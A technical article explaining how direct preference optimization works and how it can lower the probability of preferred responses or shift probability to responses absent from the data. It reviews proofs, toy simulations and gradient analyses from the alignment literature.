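# Likelihood displacement and the exploitation of out-of-distribution responses in offline preference optimization

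## How preference training works and what the two failures are

Offline preference optimization is a family of methods for adjusting a language model, after its initial training, towards responses that people or a judging model prefer. The training data are a fixed set of pairs, each consisting of a preferred response y+ and a dispreferred response y- to the same prompt x. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a less compute-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

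DPO can lower the probability of responses that the data mark as better, and it can raise the probability of responses that appear nowhere in the data, some of them unsafe. Its loss function does not reveal either failure. Most of the founding work on these failures dates from 2024 and used models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes the falling probability of preferred responses as a critical issue for DPO and similar methods.

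### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

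π(y | x) = π(first token | x) × π(second token | x, first token) × …

The symbol π stands for the model, often called a policy in this field. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, which add up over the tokens. All logarithms here are natural.

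The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. If training takes probability away from some responses, the others must gain the same total amount, whatever the loss function, but the loss function can influence which responses gain.

### Rewards, preferences and the KL penalty

DPO derives from an older procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) put into its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to raise the probability of example responses. Contractors wrote these examples for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate 6-billion-parameter network, the reward model, learned to predict which responses they preferred. Finally,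 the SFT model generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of someone preferring y1 to y2 is

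P(y1 beats y2) = exp r(x, y1) / [exp r(x, y1) + exp r(x, y2)] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Only the difference matters. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, a fact that DPO later exploits. To fit the reward model, one minimizes −ln σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) over the pairs.

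A learned reward is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones it came from. If PPO pursues the score without restraint, the score can keep rising while true quality declines, which is known as overoptimization. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which here plays the part of the reference model, the fixed starting point against which one measures change. The full objective is to maximize

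average of r(x, y) over the model's own responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The measure is not symmetric:

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln(π / π_ref) over responses from the trained model

forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π) = average of ln(π_ref / π) over responses from the reference model

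The RLHF penalty is a reverse KL. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that estimating reverse KL requires fresh responses from the model being trained, while estimating forward KL requires only responses from the reference model, which can be collected in advance.

Forward and reverse KL also react to different changes. Suppose training raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and scales all the others down by the same factor. Reverse KL is then about 2.76 and forward KL about 0.69. If the model instead stops producing responses that made up half of the reference model's output and scales up the rest by the same factor, reverse KL is only 0.69, but forward KL is infinite. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls forward KL "mode-covering" because it penalizes the model for giving too little probability to responses the reference model would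 produce. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says reverse KL penalizes the model only "in regions where it actually places mass". Reverse KL is therefore the better guard against new and strange responses, provided it is computed on samples from the current model.

### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective above has an exact solution, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The derivation takes four steps.

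1. Write the objective as a single average over the model's responses, r(x, y) − β ln(π / π_ref), and divide by −β. Maximizing the original is the same as minimizing the average of ln(π / π_ref) − r/β.

2. Define a new distribution π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − ln Z(x). Since Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, the best model is π\* itself: the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

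3. Nobody can compute Z, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. But one can turn the formula round and express the reward through the model: r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

4. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair share a prompt and hence the same β ln Z(x), and the difference cancels it.

What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

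loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − ln(π(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) ] )

The term in brackets is the margin, which is the log-probability of y+ minus that of y-, each measured relative to the reference model. For a single response, β ln(π / π_ref) is called the implicit reward because it replaces the reward model's score.

The cancellation of Z(x) in step 4 reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also removes the only term that depended on the reward of every possible response to the prompt, including those no one had compared. The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in each comparison. β and the division by π_ref remain from the KL penalty, but training no longer measures any divergence. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) state in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that the loss therefore constrains only the relative margin between the two responses, not their absolute probabilities or which responses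 gain the probability they lose.

### Fresh samples against stored pairs

PPO continually samples responses from the model being trained, scores them with the reward model, and applies the KL penalty. If training has made a bad response common, that response will appear among the samples and be subject to both. How well this works depends on the quality of the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that PPO keeps applying the reward model to new responses, which may lie outside the range where its scores are meaningful, and that the KL term alone has not been enough to prevent exploitation of the reward model's errors.

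DPO removes both the reward model and the sampling. Each update uses four log-probabilities per pair, those of y+ and y- under the trained model and under the reference model. DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO trains online, on responses that the current model has just produced. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. They presented the two methods as optimizing the same objective, but later proofs and experiments have cast doubt on that claim.

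In the original DPO recipe, the preference pairs should come from the SFT model, which then serves as the reference. If no such model is available, as with public datasets of unknown origin, the recipe is to fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use that as the reference, which narrows the gap between the data and the model. Neither measure adds samples from the model as it changes during training.

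### A refusal example

A small example shows what the loss does not determine. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and, unrealistically, has only four possible responses. The reference model assigns probability 0.30 to y+, a refusal; 0.30 to y-, a worse-worded refusal; 0.20 to another refusal; and 0.20 to a harmful answer. The data contain only the pair (y+, y-), and β is 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper.

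Before training, both ratios to the reference model are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the probability of y+ from 0.30 to 0.15 and that of y- from 0.30 to 0.01. The log-ratio is ln(0.15/0.30) = −0.693 for y+ and ln(0.01/0.30) = −3.401 for y-. The margin is therefore 2.708, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.271. The loss falls by almost a fifth, to −ln σ(0.271) ≈ 0.567, even though the probability of y+ has halved.

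That leaves a probability of 0.84 for the two responses outside the pair. The other refusal may have 0.64 and the harmful answer 0.20, or the reverse. The loss formula uses neither number, so the loss is 0.567 in both cases. Both responses started at 0.20, so the KL divergence from the reference model is also the same.

| Response | Reference model | y+ gains what y- loses | y+ falls, other refusal gains | y+ falls, harmful answer gains | y+ rises, harmful answer gains |
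| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y+ (a refusal) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| y- (a worse-worded refusal) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Another refusal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.531 |

With the probability of y- held at 0.01, a higher probability for y+ does lower the loss, which falls to 0.510 if y+ gains all the probability that y- lost. But the loss also falls to 0.510 if y+ stays at 0.15 and y- drops further, from 0.01 to about 0.0025. A reader of the training log could not tell these outcomes apart.

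### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the probability of y+ "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The same definition applies to a single pair, by comparing ln π(y+ | x) before and after training. Some papers use "probability displacement" for a narrower event. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the probabilities of both responses approach zero.

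If the loss on a pair falls while the probability of the preferred response y+ also falls, the probability of the dispreferred response y- must have fallen by a larger factor. Mouiche and Bahi measured this on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, after DPO training on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of dispreferred responses by 26.35, so the margin between them, which DPO trains the model to increase, grew by 14.45. A drop of 11.90 in natural log-probability divides the probability by about 150,000.

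Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as y+, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the refusal example, a shift toward the other refusal is benign and a shift toward the harmful answer is catastrophic. Displacement includes both cases, so a drop in the probability of y+ during training does not prove that the model was harmed.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect the probability of the preferred response y+ to fall. The reference model is commonly fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so they look roughly like samples from it, and the average of ln(π(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) over them is approximately the negative of the forward KL divergence. That quantity starts at zero and can never be positive, so any movement away from the reference model shows up as a decline. The approximation is loose because y+ is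 the better of two responses rather than a typical sample, and a model could in principle raise this average. Song and colleagues argue that the decline can even be desirable. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a model that generalizes well should move probability from both to a better response that is not in the data. Neither argument guarantees that the probability taken from y+ goes to good responses.

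### Exploitation of out-of-distribution responses

The second failure concerns which responses gain probability. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO can find solutions that exploit out-of-distribution responses. The trained model can achieve a low loss while favouring responses that the preference data never covered, and whose quality the data therefore give no reason to trust. They present this as the counterpart of a familiar weakness of PPO, in which a reward model assigns high scores to unfamiliar responses and PPO then trains the model to produce them. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is equally unconstrained for responses outside the data, and a high implicit reward means that the response's probability has risen.

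In this literature, "out-of-distribution" can mean a response absent from the preference data, which is how the term is used from here on, or one that the reference model would never produce. The harmful answer in the example is out of distribution only in the first sense, since the reference model already gives it one time in five. The distinction matters for PPO's defence because reverse KL is infinite for a model that produces responses the reference model never would, but finite for one that only makes an existing bad response more common.

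Either failure can occur without the other. The last column of the table shows exploitation without displacement. The probability of y+ rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and the loss falls to 0.531, but the probability of the harmful answer more than doubles because it gains probability that y- lost. Monitoring only the preferred responses would not reveal the problem.

Displacement can occur without exploitation only if a prompt has more than one pair. With a single pair, if both responses lose probability, it must go to responses outside the data, and the only open question is whether those responses are good. Suppose the dataset has a second pair for the same prompt, in which annotators preferred the other refusal to the harmful answer. If y+ then drops to 0.15 while the other refusal rises to 0.64, displacement has occurred for the original pair, but the probability has gone to a response that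 annotators preferred. The second pair also breaks the tie between the two splits, because its loss is 0.637 when the other refusal gains and 0.753 when the harmful answer does. Coverage is how well the data include the responses that a trained model might produce, and here one more comparison adds the coverage that the loss needed to distinguish the two splits. Real prompts have far more than four possible responses, and a preference dataset typically compares two of them.

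## Proofs and toy simulations of probability moving to responses outside the data

In the refusal example, the DPO loss was the same whether a harmless refusal or a harmful answer gained probability. Three papers from 2024 prove general versions of that result, each by describing the models that minimize the loss. The evidence on whether training reaches a bad minimum comes instead from simulations with 8 to 500 possible responses.

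### Ideal PPO solutions as a subset of DPO solutions

Xu and colleagues compared two sets of models. The first contains every model that ideal PPO could produce by fitting a reward model to the preference pairs as well as possible and then exactly maximizing the KL-penalized reward. The second contains every model that minimizes the DPO loss on the same pairs. They proved that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so DPO can also produce models that ideal PPO cannot.

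The proof that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution uses the same substitution as the derivation of DPO. If a reward function r fits the pairs as well as possible, the ideal PPO model for r has r as its implicit reward, apart from a constant that cancels within each pair. Its DPO loss therefore equals the fitting loss of r. No model can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then fit the pairs better than r does. So if ideal PPO produces a model that exploits an error in such a reward model, that model also minimizes the DPO loss.

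A counterexample with three responses shows that the DPO set is larger. The data contain one pair, in which y1 beats y2.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideal PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One DPO minimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for y1 and y2, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is 0 and a is positive. The loss is therefore the same whether a is 0.1 or 1, and when a is 0.1, the remaining 0.9 can go to y3. PPO cannot produce this model because its solution multiplies each reference probability by some factor, which leaves y3 at its reference probability of zero.

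The strict gap between the two sets depends on that zero, but a language model's softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. When every reference probability is positive, any model with positive probabilities is the ideal PPO solution for its own implicit reward. If the model also minimizes the DPO loss, that reward fits the preference pairs as well as possible, so the two sets coincide. PPO then has an advantage only if something limits the reward model.

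Suppose the reference probability of y3 is 0.01 and β is 0.1. If a reward model overrated y3 and scored it 0.61 above y1, ideal PPO would make y3 nine times as likely as y1, as in the DPO solution. If y3 were instead a particular 100-token response whose tokens each had probability 0.4, its reference probability would be about 10^-40, and the reward model would have to score it about 9.4 above y1 to produce the same ratio. The KL penalty therefore protects well against responses that the reference model would almost never produce, but poorly against those it produces occasionally.

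### Why a finite dataset leaves many minima

In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rewriting DPO as a logistic regression. Every possible combination of prompt and response has its own coordinate. Each preference pair is a query vector with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else, and the model is a vector of log-ratios, ln π − ln π_ref. The dot product of a query vector and the model vector is the margin for that pair, and the loss depends only on the margins.

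The query vectors form a matrix Q with one row per preference pair and one column per possible combination of prompt and response. Adding any vector in the null space of Q to the model vector leaves the loss unchanged. This null space is enormous because Q has far more columns than rows. A preference dataset might have 100,000 pairs, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens to a single prompt.

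A change must also keep the probabilities summing to one. Rafailov and colleagues therefore lower the log-probability of some responses in the data without changing any margin, then raise the probability of a response outside the data until the sum is one again. They can do this by any amount, so infinitely many minima place weight on out-of-distribution responses. Their proposition requires each prompt to have a response outside the data, which is nearly always true. It also requires a null-space vector that involves only responses in the data.

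Every preference dataset meets this requirement, although they describe it as the harder one to meet. Each query vector contains one +1 and one −1, so lowering the log-probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount changes no margin. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, starting from any minimum, one can multiply the probabilities of a prompt's compared responses by a common factor, spread the remainder over the other responses in any way, and still have a minimum. The same rescaling also leaves the loss unchanged away from the minimum. In the refusal example, the loss is 0.510 when y+ has probability 0.59 and y- has 0.01, and also when they have 0.059 and 0.001, which leaves 0.94 for responses outside the pair.

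Rafailov and colleagues illustrate their proposition with contradictory preferences. One annotator prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody has rated y3. The sum of the two losses is lowest when the margin between y1 and y2 is zero. If the reference model gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the trained model only has to do the same. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, but so do probabilities arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1), such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). Training can therefore move almost all the probability from the two rated responses to the unrated one.

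When preference labels don't conflict, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so no finite margin minimizes it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a free parameter for each response. A minimum then requires only that the probability of every dispreferred response go to zero while each preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. The minima therefore include models that give nearly all their probability to unseen responses and almost none to the preferred ones. This holds for every positive β, which can slow the approach to such a model but doesn't change the minima. They consider the assumption close to practice, since most prompts have only one or a few comparisons and models have billions of parameters. *C2-DPO*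 (2025) attributes the problem to having two unknown probabilities for each pair but only one equation from minimizing the loss. The solutions to that equation include the limit in which both probabilities go to zero.

The extra minima disappear when there are enough comparisons to link all the responses to one another. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO problem is convex and has a single solution if the reference model and the distribution that supplies the pairs both give every response positive probability. In that case, the only change that preserves every margin is to add the same constant to all the log-probabilities, which is impossible because probabilities must sum to one. Three comparisons would be enough to link the four responses in the refusal example, but no dataset can link 10^500 responses.

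### Coverage and the leftover probability

Song and colleagues objected that the earlier counterexample relies on assumptions too unfavorable to DPO. It assumes that people prefer y1 to y2 with certainty, which in the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and it allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong. They instead assumed that true rewards lie between −R and R, and that the implicit reward is nearly correct on average, with a mean squared error of at most ε over responses drawn from the reference model. DPO can still fail under these assumptions.

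Their result depends on two definitions of coverage. Both require that a model give no response more than C times its probability under the reference model. Global coverage requires this of every possible model, including one that always gives the same response, so the reference model must give each response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires it only of models within a fixed reverse KL divergence of the reference model.

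Suppose global coverage fails because the reference model produces y1 and y2 but never y3. The ideal model then divides all its probability between y1 and y2. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by √ε for both, each probability is multiplied by exp(−√ε/β), and y3 receives the remaining 1 − exp(−√ε/β). With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implicit reward gives y3 a probability of 0.095, and an error of 0.1 gives it 0.63. The DPO loss cannot correct this error because it is the same for both responses and cancels from the margin between them.

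That makes the model's reverse KL infinite and its score on the KL-penalized objective minus infinity. This comes entirely from the KL term, since true rewards are bounded and the proof does not assume that y3 is a bad response. With a softmax reference model, the penalty would be finite. If the reference probability of y3 were 10^-40, a model giving it a probability of 0.095 would incur a penalty of about 0.85 from y3 at β = 0.1.

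Under global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a constant times C√ε. For reward-based training they prove a bound of the same form with the smaller C of local coverage. The improvement comes from a limit on reverse KL. Suppose every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′. The reference model itself scores at least −R′ on the penalized objective, because its KL from itself is zero. The trained model maximizes that objective, so it scores at least as much, and its average reward cannot exceed R′. Hence

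R′ − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ −R′, and so KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

When R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows a response with a reference probability of two in a billion to reach a probability of 1.

The guarantee depends on the bound R′. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if the learned reward of y3 could grow without limit, the guarantee would fail on the same counterexample, because reward-based training would put all its probability on y3. They consider this unrealistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable bound.

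The distinction between global and local coverage is also less sharp for softmax models. Every softmax reference model has global coverage for some C, but if the rarest response has probability 10^-40, C is at least 10^40 and the guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful. The local constant is never larger than the global one, though it too can be very large. For such models, Song and colleagues establish a difference between two upper bounds on error. They also prove that local coverage is sufficient for reward-based training, but leave open whether it is necessary.

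### When covering every response is not enough

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, dispute that good coverage makes DPO safe. The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. A network with a finite number of parameters can represent only some of them, so its implicit rewards form a limited set that usually excludes the true reward function. Gopalan et al. prove that minimizing the DPO loss finds the reward function in this set with the smallest average error in predicted preferences, where each pair of responses is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Changing those frequencies can change which reward function DPO learns, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled comparisons.

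The counterexample has three responses, a1, a2 and a3, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, so coverage is as good as it can be. But the model has a single adjustable parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the probability of a1 therefore always lowers that of a2, the best response. If most comparisons in the data are between a1 and a3, DPO will raise θ to fit them, because a1 beats a3.

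The size of the effect depends on β. When β is 1 and the a1–a3 comparisons dominate, DPO sets θ close to 1. The probability of a2 then falls from 0.33 to 0.09 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Given enough data, a separate reward model that can give each response any score would learn that a2 is best, even if only a small share of the comparisons involved it. Reward-based training would then lower θ. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly concludes, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, that DPO and RLHF may produce very different models depending on the distribution of the data.

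This is consistent with the theorem that global coverage suffices, because Song and colleagues also assume that the implicit reward is accurate on average, and no value of θ makes it accurate in the one-parameter example. Coverage helps only to the extent that the model can express the rewards. It is uncertain how far this applies to large networks. Gopalan and colleagues derive their general results for large β, which keeps the trained model near the reference, whereas a β of 0.1 is common in practice. A billion-parameter model is also far more flexible than their example, though it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

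Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the difference between the two methods to the reference model. Write δ for the log-probability of y+ minus that of y-. The ideal RLHF model has

δ = δ_ref + (r(y+) − r(y−))/β.

If the reference model favours y- strongly enough, δ_ref outweighs the reward term and the ideal RLHF model still favours y-. They state that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this does not happen for any pair in the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, the ideal RLHF model favoured y- in 45.5% of pairs.

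The "only if" in Yang and colleagues' condition is doubtful. In an appendix, they concede that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ, but argue that the DPO loss keeps falling as δ grows, so DPO pushes δ toward infinity while RLHF stops at a finite value. That difference results from giving each pair a single label, and it applies equally when the RLHF value is positive. If many annotators label each pair, with votes that follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the DPO loss for the pair is lowest at exactly the RLHF value of δ, even if that value is negative. Kim and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues likewise prove that the ideal RLHF model also minimizes the expected DPO loss when the model can express the true reward. Yang and colleagues' condition is better understood as a test of whether RLHF itself would come to agree with the annotators.

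Their measurement still shows how often a model could improve on a pair relative to the reference and yet continue to favour the worse response. The 45.5% figure depends partly on the scale of the rewards. The reward term averaged only 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02 and a predicted win rate of 50.5% for y+. But δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69, probably in part because longer responses have lower probabilities. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would raise the average reward term to 20, which is less than half of that standard deviation.

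Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data before running DPO on the rest. The share of pairs that failed their condition was 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, respectively. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, was 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. The win rate did not fall steadily, and the runs that used more data for fine-tuning also had fewer pairs left for DPO.

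### Whether gradient training reaches a bad minimum

None of these proofs follows a training run from start to finish. Gradient descent takes a particular path from the reference model, and that path may not lead to any of the bad minima. Gopalan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output a model like the one in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

In the simplest kind of model, gradient descent does not move probability to the harmful answer. Suppose the refusal example has an independent softmax score for each of its four responses. Each gradient step raises the score of y+ and lowers that of y- by the same amount, and the other two scores do not change. By the time the probability of y- has fallen from 0.30 to 0.01, that of y+ has risen from 0.30 to 0.87 and that of the harmful answer has fallen from 0.20 to 0.06. With further training, the probability of y+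 approaches 1. Models that favour the harmful answer can have equally low losses, but gradient descent moves away from them.

Kim and colleagues reached a related conclusion in an idealized setting where updating one response does not affect the others. In this setting, a gradient step does not change the probability of any response outside the data. They consider this a limitation because a model that starts out bad on such responses stays bad on them.

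Real networks use the same parameters for every response. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the probability of y+ rose, that of y- fell, and those of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to y+ also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. Shared parameters therefore let DPO change the probabilities of unseen responses, which can be helpful or harmful.

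Xu and colleagues tested a small shared network on a grid of 8 prompts and 8 responses. The correct response to each prompt lay on the diagonal, and a randomly created dataset compared only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of several responses that the data did not cover, one of them from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO still found the correct answers and gave low probability to the responses that DPO had raised, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Since the reference probability here was 0.11, the result does not depend on the reference probability of zero used in their proof. DPO and PPO can therefore reach different solutions even where PPO could in principle reach the same ones. An experiment this small is weak evidence of how often this happens in a language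 model.

Rafailov and colleagues built a task closer to text generation. A model makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences, much like three-token responses with a three-word vocabulary. They first fine-tuned a recurrent neural network on three of the sequences. Then they trained it on a single preference between two of those three, a deliberately extreme shortage of data. They compared three losses, where t is β times the margin:

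- DPO: −ln σ(t)
- Identity preference optimization (IPO): (t − 1)²
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC): max(0, 1 − t)

With all three losses, the model put a substantial share of the probability on sequences outside the pair, mostly on a few of them, and the trend was similar for β of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. IPO and SLiC stop rewarding a larger margin once t reaches 1, so an endless push to widen it cannot be the whole explanation. All three losses do, however, depend only on the difference between the two responses.

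DPO's results varied between runs. In one run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three repetitions gave noisy results. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the noise to the loss having many solutions that give different amounts of probability to unseen sequences. One of the three sequences used for fine-tuning was not in the preference pair, so a shift of probability to it would count as out of distribution but would not be strange.

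Song and colleagues simulated 500 responses with random rewards between −10 and 10. They drew 10,000 comparisons from only the first 250 and trained DPO for 5,000 iterations, treating each response as independent. The average probability of the uncovered responses rose. This result is harder to interpret, because with independent softmax scores, a uniform start and plain gradient descent, that average could only have stayed the same or fallen. Each comparison raises one covered score and lowers another by the same amount, so the sum of the covered scores stays fixed. Since those scores start equal, the total of their exponentials cannot fall, and the uncovered responses cannot gain probability. The rise must come from some other feature of the set-up, such as the starting point or the optimizer. In a companion experiment with shared features, DPO correctly raised the probability of the best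 response even though it was not in the data.

Training also stops far short of the minima that the proofs describe. With β at 0.1, reducing the loss on one pair to 0.01 requires the ratio of π(y+) to π(y−) to grow by a factor of about 10^20. The margin of 14.45 that Mouiche and Bahi measured in Pythia-410M corresponds to a factor of about 2 million. Fisch and colleagues observe that β affects only how fast the model approaches the minima, but in a run of limited length that speed determines how far the model gets, so β still affects the result. The location of the minima therefore cannot explain why the preferred response loses probability early in training, which depends on how a gradient step on one response changes the probabilities of the others.

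## Why gradient training can lower the probability of the preferred response

A DPO update combines two movements of the model's parameters, one that raises the log-probability of y+ and one that lowers that of y-. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so each movement also changes the probability of the other response. Let g+ be the gradient of ln π(y+ | x), which is the direction in parameter space that raises this log-probability fastest, and let g− be the gradient of ln π(y− | x). For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

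−β c (g+ − g−), with c = σ(implicit reward of y− − implicit reward of y+).

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, in the direction g+ − g−. The factor c starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, which changes the step size but not the direction.

### Gradient entanglement

A small step of size η changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

change in ln π(y+) ≈ C (‖g+‖² − g+·g−)

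change in ln π(y−) ≈ C (g+·g− − ‖g−‖²)

where C = ηβc is positive, the dot stands for the inner product and ‖g‖ is the length of g. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this "gradient entanglement" because the change in each response depends on the gradient of the other. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by C‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative. There is no such guarantee for either response on its own.

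The preferred response y+ loses probability when g+·g− exceeds ‖g+‖². Equivalently, the cosine of the angle between the gradients must exceed ‖g+‖/‖g−‖. A cosine is at most 1, so this can happen only if g− is longer than g+. If g− is 1.25 times as long, the cosine must exceed 0.8, and if g− is twice as long, it must exceed 0.5. When g+ is longer and the two gradients point in similar directions, both responses can gain probability, which is a separate problem if y− is unsafe.

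In Yuan and colleagues' runs on a dataset of Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses sometimes rose together and sometimes fell together. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO, both tended to fall. They report that g−, the gradient of the dispreferred response's log-probability, is often longer than g+, the gradient for the preferred response. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO tends to shorten g+ and make their log-probabilities more likely to fall.

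Under the same approximation, the log-probability of any third response z changes by C g_z·(g+ − g−), so it rises if g_z has a larger inner product with g+ than with g−. The way a network computes its scores explains which responses gain and why the gradients of y+ and y− are so often similar.

### Single-token responses

Razin and colleagues first analyzed the simplest case, in which the model trains on one prompt and y+ and y- are single tokens. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has an output vector W_z, and its score is the inner product W_z·h. Both tokens have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when we subtract their log-probabilities. The difference is therefore (W+ − W−)·h, where W+ and W− are the output vectors of y+ and y-. A gradient step increases this difference by moving h along W+ − W−, W+ in the direction of h, and W− in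 the opposite direction to h.

Moving h changes the score of every token in the vocabulary by an amount proportional to W_z·(W+ − W−). A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Applied to y+, this rule gives the first theorem of Razin and colleagues. The log-probability of y+ changes at a rate proportional to

m − (1 − p+ + p−) W+·W− − Σ p_z W_z·(W+ − W−),

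where p is a token's current probability and the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The term m depends on the lengths of W+, W− and h. It is never negative, so it always works in favour of y+. Similar output vectors for y+ and y- work against y+, and so do other likely tokens whose output vectors point along W+ − W−.

In their second theorem, the change in log-probability for each token z outside the pair is proportional to W_z·(W+ − W−), plus a quantity that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens best aligned with W+ − W− therefore gain most in log-probability, whether or not they are similar in meaning to y+. Both theorems also hold for IPO and SLiC, since the shape of the loss affects only how fast the log-probabilities change.

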